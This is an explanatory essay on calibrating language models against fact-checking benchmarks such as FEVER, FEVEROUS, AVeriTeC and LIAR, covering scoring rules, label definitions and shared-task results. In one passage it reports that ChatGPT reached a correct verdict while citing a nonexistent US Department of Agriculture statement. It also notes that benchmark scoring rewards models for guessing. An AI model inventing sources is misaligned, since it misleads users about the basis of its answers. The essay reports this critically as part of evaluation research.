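# Fact-checking benchmarks as calibration targets for AI systems that judge the truth of their own outputs

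## What would it mean to calibrate a model against a fact-checking benchmark?

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. AI researchers apply the same standard to language models. Suppose a model writes that the Danube flows through ten countries and, when asked, says there is an 80% chance that this is true. The statement is true, but that doesn't show the model is well calibrated, because a badly calibrated model could have given the same answer. To measure calibration, researchers need many statements, each with a stated confidence and a known truth value.

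Forecasters can check a forecast by waiting to see the weather, but someone other than the model has to look up its claims about rivers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models generally lack access to verifiable ground truth, and treats well-calibrated confidence as a more realistic aim than output that is always true. If the model also graded its own statements, a mistaken fact could produce both the wrong statement and the wrong grade.

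*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes fact-checking as assessing whether claims in speech or writing are true, and notes that a single claim can take a professional hours or days. To help automate this work, researchers have built benchmarks, which are collections of claims that people have already checked. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), one of the best known, contains 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real-world claims drawn from the work of fact-checking organisations. Most benchmarks label a claim supported if the permitted evidence backs it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and not enough information (NEI) if the evidence does neither.

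To calibrate a model against such a benchmark is to treat the model's confidences as forecasts and the checkers' verdicts as the weather.

### Scoring a probability

The standard score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to hedge or play the system. In its modern form, the Brier score takes the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it, and averages over all N claims:

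Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the model was certain and wrong every time. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the error rewards the model for stating accurate probabilities. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true with probability r, and the model states q. Its expected score is r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q², which rearranges to r(1 − r) + (q − r)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals r, so stating any other probability makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

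Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and frequency more directly. The analyst sorts claims into bins by confidence, finds the absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and the share of its claims that are true, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of claims. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, uses ten bins with the same number of predictions in each. The choice of bins can change the result, so two published figures are not always comparable.

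Here is a model's record on ten invented claims, six of them true:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.03 | 2 × 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.67 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |

The squared errors add up to 1.60, so the Brier score is 0.16. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20, or about 0.10. (Ten claims are enough for the arithmetic and for nothing else: no group of five can be exactly 90% true.)

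Now take a second model that says 60% to every one of these claims. Six in ten are true, so its calibration error is zero, and on that measure it beats the first model. It is also useless, because it gives a reader no way to tell a true claim from a false one. The Brier score catches the trick, at 0.24 against 0.16. Brier's own example makes the same point. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and his forecaster scored 0.19 where a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. (His scale ran from 0 to 2, so the modern equivalents are half that.)

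The base rate, or share of true claims, also depends on how people assemble a benchmark. Among claims labeled supported or refuted, 73% are supported in FEVER's training set, compared with about 33% in AVeriTeC's. A model that assigned every claim a 73% probability of being true would look perfectly calibrated on FEVER but be about 40 points too high on AVeriTeC.

The constant model lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The ten claims yield 24 such pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the same confidence in 6 and the lower confidence in 2, for an AUROC of 19/24, or 0.79. The constant model gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. AUROC doesn't measure calibration,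 so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.79.

The Brier score depends on both. Only about 0.013 of the first model's 0.16 comes from miscalibration. The rest arises because the 90% and 70% groups each mix true claims with false ones. A good calibration figure can therefore mean very little on its own. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found weak discrimination across all the methods it tried in languages with little training data, and concluded that this makes the calibration measured there less useful.

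Differences in accuracy can also distort comparisons of calibration between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model attaches the same confidence q to all its answers and gets a share a of them right, its expected calibration error is |a − q|. Two models that are both "100% sure" of every answer will score 0.10 and 0.30 if they are right 90% and 70% of the time, although they handle confidence in the same way. For this reason alone, stronger models tend to look better calibrated.

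A model may also abstain, that is, decline to give a verdict. Coverage is the share of claims that get one, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those claims. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, describes a system that gave verdicts on 89 of 95 claims and got 87 right, so its coverage was 93.7% and its selective accuracy 97.8%. If the six refusals count as errors, accuracy drops to 91.6%. (The same underlying model, made to answer everything after a web search, got 93 right, so in this small test abstaining bought no accuracy.)

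Scoring a refusal as a probability is awkward. Yang entered each one as 50% for the Brier score. For calibration error, Yang kept the confidence that came with the "uncertain" verdict and marked the verdict wrong. A system that was 90% sure the evidence was inadequate would then count as badly overconfident, which seems like the wrong conclusion.

### Getting a number out of a model

All these scores require a probability from the model, and the simplest way to get one is to ask. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had chat models give an answer along with a probability that it was correct, and found that calibration usually improved when the models first listed several possible answers. They also let models choose among phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. This conversion loses information because,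 as Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, each phrase covers a range of probabilities and different people read it differently. Plain percentages shift with the wording of the request, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of stated confidence try only one wording.

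Kadavath and colleagues introduced a way to measure a model's confidence without asking it to state a number. The model first answers a question. A fresh prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers can read off the probability of the "True" option, which they called P(True). The method can be applied to a benchmark by putting the claim in place of the proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples helped, mostly by improving calibration rather than discrimination. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Tian and colleagues avoided this requirement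 by asking the model repeatedly and counting how often it answered "True".

One can also measure a model's confidence by repetition alone, asking the same question ten or twenty times with some randomness in the model's choice of words and taking the share of replies that agree. Counting verdicts is enough for a claim with a fixed wording, but open questions need a judge to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Agreement shows only that a model is consistent, since a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it in every reply.

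Repeated sampling also makes it easy to confuse two kinds of confidence. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance that a particular answer is correct from the chance that the model would answer the question correctly if asked repeatedly. A model can be right on 60% of its attempts at a question even though the answer the user sees is wrong. Fact-checking labels apply to particular claims, so they can be used to check the model's confidence in a particular answer.

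Researchers can also ignore the model's words and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether a statement is true. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes the statement. Several studies have found that they carry signs of truth or falsehood that do not appear in the text the model writes. However, a probe must be trained on statements already labeled true or false, whereas the other methods can do without labels until scoring.

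With any method, it matters whether the confidence score refers to the claim or to the verdict. A model that is 90% confident in a verdict of "refuted" gives the claim itself a 10% chance of being true.

### Testing and training

A set of outcomes can serve as a calibration target in two ways. The first is testing, in which researchers leave the model unchanged and use the labels to check how far its confidence can be trusted. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used three fact-checking benchmarks this way to compare models' stated confidence with the paper's own measure. That measure combined the probabilities a model gave to "true" and "false" with a check on whether its explanations were consistent when it was told to assume first one verdict and then the other.

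Training uses the benchmark's labels to adjust the model's confidence. The simplest version is temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter that makes all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme. Kadavath and colleagues tried it on a model tuned with human feedback that had looked very poorly calibrated, and one temperature largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations. On true-or-false claims, temperature scaling doesn't change how claims rank by confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination.

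Heavier training can produce calibration that doesn't carry over to other tasks. In another experiment, the same researchers sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and trained a classifier to predict whether the model would know the answer. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the classifier learned to predict the proportion of correct answers instead of a yes or no. It was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

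Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, offers a more direct route. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary rewards for correct answers hurt calibration, which makes sense, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound answer. It adds a Brier score to the reward, so that the model is rewarded both for being right and for stating the right confidence. The paper proves that this leads to predictions that are both accurate and calibrated, where calibration is measured against whatever outcomes the reward uses.

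Labels therefore need to be more accurate for training than for testing. If a group of labels turns out to be wrong, an analyst can drop those claims and recompute the test score in an afternoon, but a model trained on them has already learned to assign high confidence to the errors. Claims used in training also can't provide a fair test afterward.

### What fact-checking data offer

The first advantage of a fact-checking benchmark is its size. If a model assigns 80% probability to each of a hundred claims, chance alone can move the share that are true by about eight points either way, while with ten thousand claims the margin is under one point. Few sources of checked statements are that large. FEVER is, and VitaminC, also built from Wikipedia, is larger still, with 488,904 claims according to the survey by Guo and colleagues.

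In the best-known fact-checking benchmarks, people decided the verdicts on claims with a fixed wording, so there is no free-form answer to match against a reference. For open questions, Tian and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether a model's answer matched the reference answer, which adds the judging model's mistakes to the measurement of the model being tested.

Many benchmarks also record the evidence behind each verdict, so a reader can check why a claim counts as refuted. But in many cases nobody has assessed the evidence itself, which is why Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". The y in the Brier formula therefore represents whether the permitted sources support a claim, which usually but not always matches whether the claim is true.

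Finally, claims that the evidence cannot settle get the verdict "not enough information" (NEI), which most tests of language models lack. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that widely used benchmarks mostly grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Including NEI claims could reward a model for holding back, but they don't fit the current scoring rules, because the Brier score needs each claim to be labelled 1 or 0. Whether a claim is NEI may also be a different question from whether it is true. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) distinguishes asking a model whether an answer is correct from asking whether the information at hand is enough to establish it. If Wikipedia has nothing on when a village school opened, a model trained on the local newspaper could still be right to put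 90% confidence in a claim about the date.

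## How are the verdicts produced, and what does each one assert?

People assign the y in the Brier formula by following written instructions, and those instructions differ between benchmarks. The same sentence can therefore get different verdicts in two benchmarks, even when the facts are the same and no one has made a mistake.

### How annotators made FEVER

Thorne and colleagues drew sentences at random from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. An annotator read one sentence and wrote short claims based on it, each giving one fact about the subject of the page. The annotators also saw the first sentence of each page that the source sentence linked to, because plain paraphrases would have been trivial to check and claims that drew freely on outside knowledge might have been impossible to check against Wikipedia. For example, given a sentence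 about India's land borders and the entry for China, one annotator wrote that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

The annotators could then alter their claims by rephrasing them, negating them, making them more specific or more general, or swapping part of them for something similar or dissimilar. In the guidelines' examples, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" or "Barack Obama visited France". An altered claim could still be true (Obama has visited France), so the verdict was still undecided. The original and altered claims together make up FEVER's 185,445 claims, which average about nine words.

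Labeling was a separate job, and the annotator knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. The annotator saw the opening sections of that page and of the pages it linked to, and could add the opening section of any other page. For a verdict of supported or refuted, the annotator also had to mark the sentences that justified it. Annotators were advised to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim, but this was not a strict limit.

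The annotators had to imagine seeing only the marked sentences and ask what those gave them reason to believe. The FEVER paper words this guideline in two ways. In the main text, a claim is supported if the sentences give "strong reason to believe" it. In the appendix, the annotator asks whether there is "stronger reason" to believe that the claim is true or that it is false. Neither version includes a number, but they set quite different tests for calibration. "Strong reason" suggests a probability of perhaps 90% or 95%, while anything over 50% would meet the "stronger reason" test.

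The worked examples suggest that the higher bar applies, at least for refuting a claim. The seven Academy Awards won by *Schindler's List* refute the claim that it received none. But a page that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that they were a lawyer, because people can have two jobs. Annotators also could not refute a claim that someone appeared in a film just because a list of their work left it out. They needed evidence such as a birth date after the film's release, or a first acting role several years after it.

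### What "supported" and NEI mean in FEVER

Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. Marking a FEVER claim "supported" means that the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, as they stood in June 2017, give good reason to believe it.

Those pages can be wrong. The guidelines told claim writers that some source sentences might be inaccurate and that checking them was not their job. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself. One page ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd. Facts can also change after a claim is labelled. India has overtaken China in population since 2017, so the claim about India's most populous neighbour, which the guidelines give as an example of a true claim, is now false. A model that gives this claim a 5% probability of being true today is right, but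 scoring it against a "supported" label would count its answer as a bad error.

The meaning of NEI is less clear. According to the main text, it applies when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, because the claim is too general or too specific. Annotators cannot establish that in three minutes. In practice, they read to the end of the page and chose NEI if they had not found enough to support or refute the claim.

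According to the appendix, annotators were to use NEI only for claims that other public information might settle. If no public source could settle a claim because it was vague, personal or implausible, they were to flag it instead. The researchers excluded the claims flagged as vague or ambiguous (6.6% of those generated). On this reading, somebody could usually look up whether an NEI claim is true, as with the opening date of the village school.

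### "Shakira is Canadian"

The claim "Shakira is Canadian" shows where "refuted" ends and NEI begins. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label it NEI, even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, which most people would take as good evidence that she isn't Canadian. This was because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to rely on their own knowledge of the world. To refute the claim, annotators would have needed more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship. The researchers had checked a sample of labels, found that some verdicts rested on too little evidence, and asked annotators to err on the side of caution.

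This caution makes sense if the marked sentences are meant to prove the verdict, but it is awkward for calibration. Few Colombians are also Canadian, so a sensible confidence in the claim, given that one sentence, might be 1%. FEVER gives this almost certainly false claim the same label as claims for which Wikipedia has no evidence either way.

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the same claim and sentence a different verdict, refuted. Aly and colleagues thought NEI was a strained verdict here, because nothing in the article suggests that Shakira could be Canadian. Their annotators asked themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" and marked the claim refuted if the answer was yes. They would be misled in this case because an article about a Canadian singer would probably mention Canada. Aly and colleagues knowingly departed from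 FEVER's rule, and they concede that theirs may leave more room for ambiguity, since the verdict depends partly on what an annotator expects a Wikipedia page to contain.

The AVeriTeC guidelines also use Shakira as an example, and they allow the verdict "refuted". They explicitly appeal to probability, arguing that there is so much information about her that a Canadian connection would almost certainly have turned up.

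### FEVEROUS: longer claims, and evidence for every verdict

FEVEROUS contains 87,026 claims, which annotators checked against whole Wikipedia articles, including tables. The claims average 25 words and often contain several facts. One names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the writer of the story it was based on, and three of that writer's pen names. Annotators marked such a claim supported only if they found evidence for every part, and refuted if any part was wrong.

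A refuted claim in FEVEROUS may therefore be mostly right. A well-calibrated model should also be less sure of a long claim than of any of its parts. If a claim has five independent details and the model is 95% sure of each, its confidence in the whole should be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

FEVEROUS annotators also had to record evidence for NEI verdicts, by marking the most relevant information they had found even though it did not settle the claim. Readers can therefore inspect these verdicts like any others and see how close the evidence came to settling the claim. FEVER has no marked sentences for its NEI claims, so Thorne and colleagues had to supply substitutes to train a system to recognise them, using either random Wikipedia sentences or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. Only 4,242 FEVEROUS claims, or 5%, are NEI.

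### AVeriTeC: real claims and a second opinion

The 4,568 claims in AVeriTeC come from social media posts, speeches, newspapers and similar sources. Schlichtkrull and colleagues collected 8,000 articles by fact-checking organisations, dropped duplicates and pages that would not open, and had the rest annotated in stages, each by a different person.

The first annotator extracted the claim and rewrote it so that it made sense on its own. For instance, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" was rewritten to name Nigeria. Predictions, opinions and claims that depended on pictures or video were excluded at this stage.

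The second annotator broke the check into questions and answered them from web pages. The answers could come from sources the fact-checkers had linked to, or from a search tool limited to pages published before the claim, but not from the fact-checking article itself. The annotator gave a verdict once the answers were sufficient, or after ten minutes without finding enough.

The third annotator saw only the claim, details such as its speaker and date, and the questions and answers. This person gave a verdict and wrote a short justification without searching for anything more. If the two verdicts matched, the claim went into the dataset. If they differed, new annotators repeated the second and third stages, and if those two also disagreed, the researchers discarded the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset went through this second round.

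The third stage catches verdicts that rest on something the second annotator knew but did not write down. It also removes claims that careful people keep disagreeing about, for which a middling confidence is often right.

The date limit gives annotators roughly the evidence a fact-checker would have had when the claim appeared, so they cannot use an article from March to judge a claim made in January. The limit is approximate because it relies on Google's estimates of when pages were published. But a language model may have been trained on the March article, and could then be confident and right about a claim that the annotators labeled "not enough evidence".

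### Four labels

AVeriTeC's "supported" means that the collected answers back the claim. "Refuted" can mean that they contradict it, or that the annotator found no trace of something that would almost certainly have left one if the claim were true. The guidelines give the example of a claim that the Indian government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. If the government's usual channels had published in English and not mentioned a shutdown, the right label would have been "refuted". They did not publish in English, so the annotator might have missed the announcement, and the right label was "not enough evidence". The claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence gets the same label, because records of an earlier one might not be online.

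As a general rule, Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked annotators to choose "not enough evidence" when the evidence left doubt about whether the claim was true. This is closer to a probability threshold than anything in FEVER, although each annotator still had to decide how much doubt was enough. Many fact-checkers call a claim false when they find nothing to support it, but annotators were asked to label such claims "not enough evidence", whatever the original article had concluded.

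The fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are accurate but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of a claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose again in 2018. Separating the two kinds of claim would help with calibration, because a model should be nearly certain that Alice has never lost an election, while evenly matched sources might justify 50% confidence.

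In the original test set, 25.5% of claims are labelled supported, 62.0% refuted, 6.3% conflicting or cherry-picked, and 6.2% not enough evidence. Most claims are refuted because journalists prefer to check claims that look false or misleading. The researchers tried to limit the imbalance by including every claim that fact-checkers had rated true in the period they covered.

### Graded scales

Some fact-checkers use finer grades. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has six: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". LIAR, a dataset that William Yang Wang published in 2017, contains about 12,800 claims with these grades, though it uses PolitiFact's older name "barely true" for mostly false.

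PolitiFact rates a statement "half true" when it is partly accurate but leaves out important details or context, so the six grades are not a scale of probabilities with "half true" at 50%. Suppose a mayor says that crime fell by 20% because of her new police patrols. Crime did fall by 20%, but it fell just as much in neighbouring towns without the patrols. A checker who has established all this can be certain that "half true" is the right grade. By contrast, the claim that a coin landed heads has a 50% chance of being true before anyone has looked, but it is not half true. The bottom of the scale does not track probability either, because "pants on fire" means that a claim is ridiculous as well as false, and being ridiculous does not make it more false.

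LIAR doesn't include evidence in a form a program can use. As Thorne and colleagues point out, systems in the first experiments on it classified claims from their wording and facts about the speaker. A system can do fairly well by learning which people and topics tend to get low truthfulness ratings, without checking the claims.

### Why a correct verdict may earn nothing

FEVER and AVeriTeC guard against this by giving a system credit for a verdict only if it also finds adequate evidence, though FEVER exempts NEI claims, which have none. The first FEVER system got 50.91% of verdicts right, compared with about 33% for guessing. When Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence, its score fell to 31.87%.

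Checking the evidence behind a verdict matters more when one label dominates. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, 71.9% of claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get that share of verdicts right without reading any evidence. Language models can also reach the right verdict but invent the reasons for it. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a claim on the vitamin content of dandelion greens, it correctly judged the claim supported but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

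Deciding what counts as adequate evidence is difficult. A FEVER system must return one complete set of the sentences that annotators marked, so it is penalised for finding good evidence that they missed. This happened in 22% of the failures that the researchers examined by hand. In AVeriTeC the same fact may appear on many websites, so the original score measured how closely a system's questions and answers resembled the annotators', and gave credit above a threshold. But two people can check the same claim in different ways. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator recorded that the country ranked ninth among 53 African countries, and another recorded that the average person there drank 7.1 litres of alcohol.

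These scores are useful for judging fact-checking systems, but they make poor calibration targets. A model can justifiably assign 90% confidence to a true claim and still score zero because it cited the wrong page. Training its confidence to predict such scores would make it underconfident about true claims. The calibration target should be the verdict label alone, with the quality of the evidence reported separately.

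### The shared tasks

Researchers compare fact-checking systems in shared tasks, which are competitions on a common hidden test set. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues describe the first AVeriTeC competition in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). Most teams relied on large commercial models. For the second competition, in 2025, Akhtar and colleagues allowed only models with openly available weights, running on a single graphics processor and averaging no more than a minute per claim. The best of seven systems scored 0.33, meaning it gave the right verdict with adequate evidence on a third of the claims.

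Much of the shortfall comes from the evidence requirement. The second-placed team, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, got 69% of verdicts right on the development set, where always answering "refuted" would get 61%. Their official score was 0.27. (That was on the test set, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

How evidence is judged also matters a great deal. In 2025 the organisers replaced word matching with a language model that splits the annotators' evidence into atomic facts and counts how many the system's evidence covers. A verdict counts only if more than half are covered. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), which describes the winning system, reports results under both methods. The system scores 0.41 under the old method, behind the organisers' simple baseline at 0.50, but the baseline drops to 0.20 under the new one. Ullrich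 and Drchal came third in 2024 with much the same design, and they suggest that the change of method may help explain their rise.

No system scored above 0.1 on claims labeled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and some teams stopped predicting these labels. Akhtar and colleagues also asked people to read a sample of the evidence that systems had retrieved and choose a verdict based on it. When the readers thought the evidence was insufficient, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time. The sample was small, but a calibration test should detect this kind of overconfidence.

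*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a successor, used the same four labels for claims that combine text with images. The top score was 0.55, compared with 0.33 the year before, but the difference doesn't show how much systems improved, because the claims were of a different kind, teams could use commercial models, and the evidence needed to score only 0.3 instead of 0.5. The winning system, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero on "not enough evidence" claims, while the organisers' much weaker baseline scored 0.19. There were only about 21 such claims, and a zero can result from inadequate evidence as well as wrong verdicts, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model better recognises what it doesn't know.

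The mix of labels has varied widely between test sets:

| Test set | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting or cherry-picked | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 33.3% | 33.3% | no such label | 33.3% |
| FEVEROUS | 43% | 38% | no such label | 19% |
| AVeriTeC, original | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| AVeriTeC, 2024 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| AVeriTeC, 2025 | 22.2% | 71.9% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
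| AVerImaTeC, 2026 | 13.9% | 78.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Among claims labeled supported or refuted, the share supported ranges from about half in FEVER and FEVEROUS to 15% in AVerImaTeC. The share can also differ within one benchmark. FEVER's designers balanced the test set, but 73% of these claims in the training set are supported.

### The labels side by side

LIAR's grades have no exact equivalents in the other datasets, so its column shows the nearest ones.

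| | FEVER | FEVEROUS | AVeriTeC | LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the verdict | Opening sections of Wikipedia pages, June 2017 | Whole Wikipedia articles, including tables, December 2020 | Web pages dated before the claim | PolitiFact's own reporting |
| Supported | The marked sentences give good reason to believe the claim | The evidence backs every part of the claim | The collected answers back the claim | "True": accurate, with nothing important missing |
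| Refuted | The marked sentences rule the claim out | The evidence contradicts at least one part, or a reader of it would feel misled by the claim | The answers contradict the claim or make it extremely unlikely | "False": inaccurate. "Pants on fire": inaccurate and ridiculous |
| Not enough information | The annotator found nothing in Wikipedia that settles the claim, which may still be very unlikely | Wikipedia does not settle the claim; the annotator marked the most relevant evidence | The evidence leaves real doubt, or the annotator could not find any | No such grade |
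| In between | No such label | No such label | The sources disagree, or the claim is accurate but misleading | "Mostly true", "half true", "barely true": how much of the claim is accurate |

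## What is lost when three labels stand in for a probability?

A benchmark loses nothing essential by labeling each claim true or false instead of giving it a probability. A record of wet and dry days is likewise enough to test a forecaster who gives percentages. Weather forecasts were the first subjective probabilities that researchers assessed this way, according to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026). A single day can't show whether 80% was the right chance of rain, but over many such days the share that are wet approaches the true frequency.

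Recent tests of language models score forecasts against yes-or-no outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses questions from a prediction market. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene, along with results from related experiments. A further experiment that the models did not see showed whether each hypothesis held. Half of them did, so always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. One version of a smaller open model, trained on the same kind of yes-or-no labels, scored 0.18.

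The only real drawback of using three labels instead of a probability is that researchers need more data to detect a model's error. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, wrote 92 problems in which the exact probability follows from the facts given, such as a set of counts. If the right answer is 40% and a model gives 63%, that one problem is enough to show the error. With a true-or-false label, 63% is defensible whether the claim is true or false, so a researcher needs a few dozen similar claims to distinguish the gap from chance.

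Fact-checking benchmarks lose more than this, because many of their verdicts are not true-or-false outcomes at all.

### NEI covers most of the scale

The clearest measurement comes from a related task, natural language inference. Annotators read a premise and judge whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). FEVER annotators do much the same with a claim and some Wikipedia sentences, and their NEI label corresponds to "neutral". In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) took about 61,600 sentence pairs that already had inference labels and asked people to estimate, on a slider, how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. Two or three people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

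One premise was that a man is singing into a microphone. Earlier annotators had labeled all five of these follow-up statements neutral:

| Statement about the man | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He is performing a song | 95% |
| He is on stage | 84% |
| His song is special and meaningful | 15% |
| He is in a bar | 14% |
| He is singing the national anthem in a crowded stadium | 0.6% |

"Neutral" is the right label for all five, since the premise neither entails nor contradicts any of them. But a model that gave all five the same probability would be badly wrong about most of them. Neutral pairs in the training data had an average probability of 42.5%, which is not close to any of the five.

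The estimates are people's guesses, not frequencies. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls such estimates subjective and often noisy, and describes a continuing debate over whether the spread in such data reflects real uncertainty or annotators' errors. But noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.6% and 95%. FEVER's NEI claims probably vary in the same way, since they include the almost certainly false claim about Shakira's nationality.

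Whether a claim is labeled NEI also depends on the evidence the annotator had. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, treat NEI as a property of a claim and its evidence together, so the same claim can be NEI against Wikipedia and supported against a newspaper archive. In some scientific datasets, according to *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), NEI instead means that the relevant research states or implies that the question is open. A confidence near 50% may well be right when trials of a drug have given mixed results, but there is no reason to expect any particular number when an annotator found no evidence.

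### A verdict is a judgment

"Supported" and "refuted" look more like probabilities of one and zero than the third label does, but neither records how much evidence the annotator decided was enough.

Instructions define the same labels differently. The guidelines in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reserve entailment for sentences that are definitely true given the premise. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) deliberately asked annotators only whether a sentence was "very probably" true. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, the prompt defines "support" as accurate with nothing significant missing, which tests completeness as well as truth.

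Strict instructions do not guarantee strict labels, either. The annotators whose work Chen and colleagues re-rated had also been asked for what was definitely true. They labeled as entailment the statement that a boy hitting a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game, but later raters gave it a probability of 78%. Those raters gave 50% to another statement that the annotators had labeled a contradiction.

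An annotator's unstated threshold for "supported" matters most when the evidence leaves a claim in some doubt. Suppose 100 claims are each 80% likely on the evidence, and 80 of them are in fact true. An annotator who marks a claim supported whenever it is more likely true than not will mark all 100 supported, while one who requires 95% certainty will mark all 100 NEI. A calibration test needs 80 claims labeled true and 20 labeled false, which neither annotator provides. Against the first annotator's labels, a model that gives every claim 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, and a model that gives every claim 100% has a perfect score of 0. Against the truth, the first model does better, scoring 0.16 to the second's 0.20.

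When annotators label a claim "supported" because the evidence makes it likely, a system scored against those labels does best by reporting 100% confidence, even if the evidence justifies only 80%. This problem doesn't arise when the evidence settles the claim, as a record of a film's release date settles a claim about when it came out.

A threshold does no harm if it is part of the question. Igoe and colleagues count a drug as raising a gene's activity only if the measured increase is more than about 41% and statistically significant. They include this rule in the hypothesis the model reads, so the model forecasts a yes-or-no outcome under a known rule.

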